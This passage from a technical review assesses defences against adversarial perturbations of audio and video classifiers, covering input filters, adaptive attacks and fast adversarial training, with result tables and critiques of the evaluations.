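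Neither attack was designed to be slow, but a slow change in colour should easily survive compression. Many compression systems predict each frame from earlier ones and discard fine spatial detail first, and a slow tint contains little fine detail. Rounding during compression could still erase a very faint tint.

### Filtering sound

Yang and colleagues report the most impressive results for audio filters, using a classifier that recognises ten one-second commands such as "yes" and "stop". The attack used a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters candidate perturbations, and made the classifier output the attacker's chosen command 84 percent of the time. Halving the sampling rate and then restoring it cut this to 3.2 percent, replacing each sample with the median of its neighbours cut it to 2.7 percent, and rounding samples to the nearest multiple of 256 cut it to 2.1 percent. Rounding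 lowered accuracy on unaltered commands by only 0.2 points.

The attack could change each sample by at most 5 units, so rounding to multiples of 256 erased nearly all of the perturbation, whether it was fast or slow. The success rates also include only recordings classified as the attacker's chosen command. Rounding restored the correct label for 63.8 percent of the attacked recordings, so about a third apparently still received a wrong label that the attacker had not chosen.

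Yang and colleagues then ran adaptive attacks, which build the filter into the optimisation. They targeted a speech recogniser and did not test the command classifier or its filters against adaptive attacks. Each cell lists the LibriSpeech result first and the Common Voice result second. The last column compares the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the recording, and numbers closer to 0 mean a louder perturbation.

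| Filter | Success of the adaptive attack | Relative level in decibels |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attack) | not given | −36.1, −35.7 |
| Halved sampling rate | 92%, 90% | −21.4, −20.9 |
| Median of neighbours | 98%, 96% | −23.6, −23.4 |
| Rounding | 98%, 100% | −11.0, −9.5 |

The attacks still got past the filters, but they had to be louder. To survive rounding, a perturbation needed about 18 to 20 times the amplitude of an ordinary one. Yang and colleagues write that listeners can ignore the increase, but a perturbation about 10 decibels below the recording's peak would often be easy to hear.

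These filters remove sound based much more on its pitch than on how quickly its loudness and frequency mix change. A seven-sample window, the width used for smoothing in these tests, lasts less than half a millisecond at 16,000 samples a second. Averaging over it keeps 99.7 percent of a 100 Hz hum but only 14 percent of a 4,000 Hz whistle. A perturbation that changes little from sample to sample therefore passes through, but one whose loudness and frequency mix change slowly survives only if the attacker keeps it at low pitches.

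Simple filters worked much less well when Su and colleagues tested them against their own attack on sound event detectors. The table shows the share of the target output that the attack still changed.

| Defence | CRNN | ATST-SED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 91.8% |
| Lower sampling rate, then restore it | 72.0% | 50.9% |
| Random noise | 80.3% | 80.9% |
| Mean of three samples | 70.6% | 62.9% |
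| Median of three samples | 76.5% | 56.8% |

Part of the difference is probably due to the size of the perturbation. On the usual amplitude scales, this attack may change a sample by more than a hundred times as much as the genetic attack could. The windows were also shorter. Su and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack, which would probably succeed more often. They also do not report how the filters affect detection on unaltered recordings, so it is unclear how much the defence would impair normal use. The perturbation isn't slow in either sense, so these results are of little use for judging defences against slow attacks.

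Speech systems often subtract the average log spectrum over a recording, or over a few seconds of it, to cancel the fixed effect of a microphone or phone line. This would also cancel a perturbation that acts like a fixed equaliser setting, the limiting case of what Xu's smoothness penalty favours. A perturbation that drifts within the averaging period would partly survive. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Su and colleagues tested this subtraction as a defence.

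### Training on attacked recordings

A filter tries to remove the perturbation, while adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to it. The method looks for network weights θ that achieve

min over θ of max over δ of J(F_θ(x + δ), y)

where J is the loss, F_θ the network and y the correct label. In each training step, an attack first looks for a perturbation within the size limit that raises the loss. The training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked input.

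The most direct evidence on smooth perturbations comes from Pialla and colleagues, whose smooth attack failed completely on 72 of 128 time series datasets after adversarial training. The attack may rarely have succeeded on some of those 72 even before the training, and it still fooled the classifier on some series in the other 56. Even so, the result shows that smoothness alone is not enough for a perturbation to fool a network trained this way.

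For video, adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each attack needs at least one extra pass through a large network, and a standard iterated attack needs several. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduce this computation in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* by generating each attack with a single gradient step from a random starting point. They add two measures because single-step training alone tends to produce networks that stronger attacks can still fool.

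The first measure splits each frame into a blurred version and the remaining fine detail, then replaces that detail with detail from another moment in the video. The new detail doesn't match the blurred picture, so the network learns to rely less on fine detail. The second measure penalises the network when its output for a lightly altered video differs from its output for a heavily altered, attacked version of the same video.

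The table shows their results on UCF101. The attack used in training could change pixels by up to 8 brightness levels, and the one used in testing, a strong combination of several methods, by up to 16.

| Network and training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18, ordinary | 51.1% | 0.8% | not given |
| 3D ResNet-18, standard adversarial | 42.5% | 24.5% | 102 minutes |
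| 3D ResNet-18, new method | 44.5% | 31.3% | 40 minutes |
| Video Swin, ordinary | 59.9% | 2.0% | not given |
| Video Swin, standard adversarial | 40.2% | 22.1% | 372 minutes |
| Video Swin, new method | 61.7% | 37.3% | 115 minutes |

The new method trains about two and a half to three times as fast as standard adversarial training. The headline figure of nearly 490 percent compares it with the slowest alternative. The table gives no time for ordinary training, so it doesn't show how much training time the protection adds. The networks are also weak even before an attack. By comparison, C3D labels at least 85 percent of unaltered UCF101 videos correctly in the experiments described earlier.

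Some of the other results suggest a problem with the evaluation. On HMDB-51, a 3D ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training correctly labelled 15.7 percent of unaltered videos, but 26.4 percent of videos altered by a weaker iterated attack with a limit of 10 levels. An attacker can always leave a video unchanged, so an attack should never raise accuracy. The tests on clean and attacked videos may have differed in some other way, so comparisons between them need caution.

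Wang and colleagues also tested whether their training method protects against attacks not used in training. Averaged over nine such attacks on UCF101, the accuracy of 3D ResNet-18 was 5.8 percent after ordinary training, 32.6 percent after standard adversarial training and 36.6 percent with the new method. Under the sparse attack of Wei and colleagues, the accuracies were 1.7, 29.6 and 34.2 percent. Training on perturbations that cover the whole clip therefore helps considerably against perturbations confined to a few frames. The nine attacks did not include the flickering attack or any slow perturbation.

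How far this protection extends to slow perturbations depends partly on their size. A network that resists every perturbation of up to 8 brightness levels also resists every slow one within that limit. The single-video flicker of Pony and colleagues averages 2.5 levels on I3D, and much of it might therefore fall within the limit. Their universal flicker averages about 40 levels, far above the limit, and slower perturbations usually have to be larger. Even within the limit, training only approximates full resistance.

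Another result suggests that training against fine perturbations could make coarse ones more effective. Wang and colleagues trained networks with two simpler versions of their method and tested them on videos with added random noise of different spatial frequencies. These networks tolerated fine-grained noise better than an ordinary network did. Their accuracy fell faster than the ordinary network's when the noise contained only the coarsest patterns, although they did better once it included somewhat finer ones. Learning to ignore fine detail had apparently made them depend more on coarse information. A tint or flicker over the whole frame is the coarsest possible perturbation, so including slow colour changes in the training would be safer than relying on training against other attacks to protect against them.
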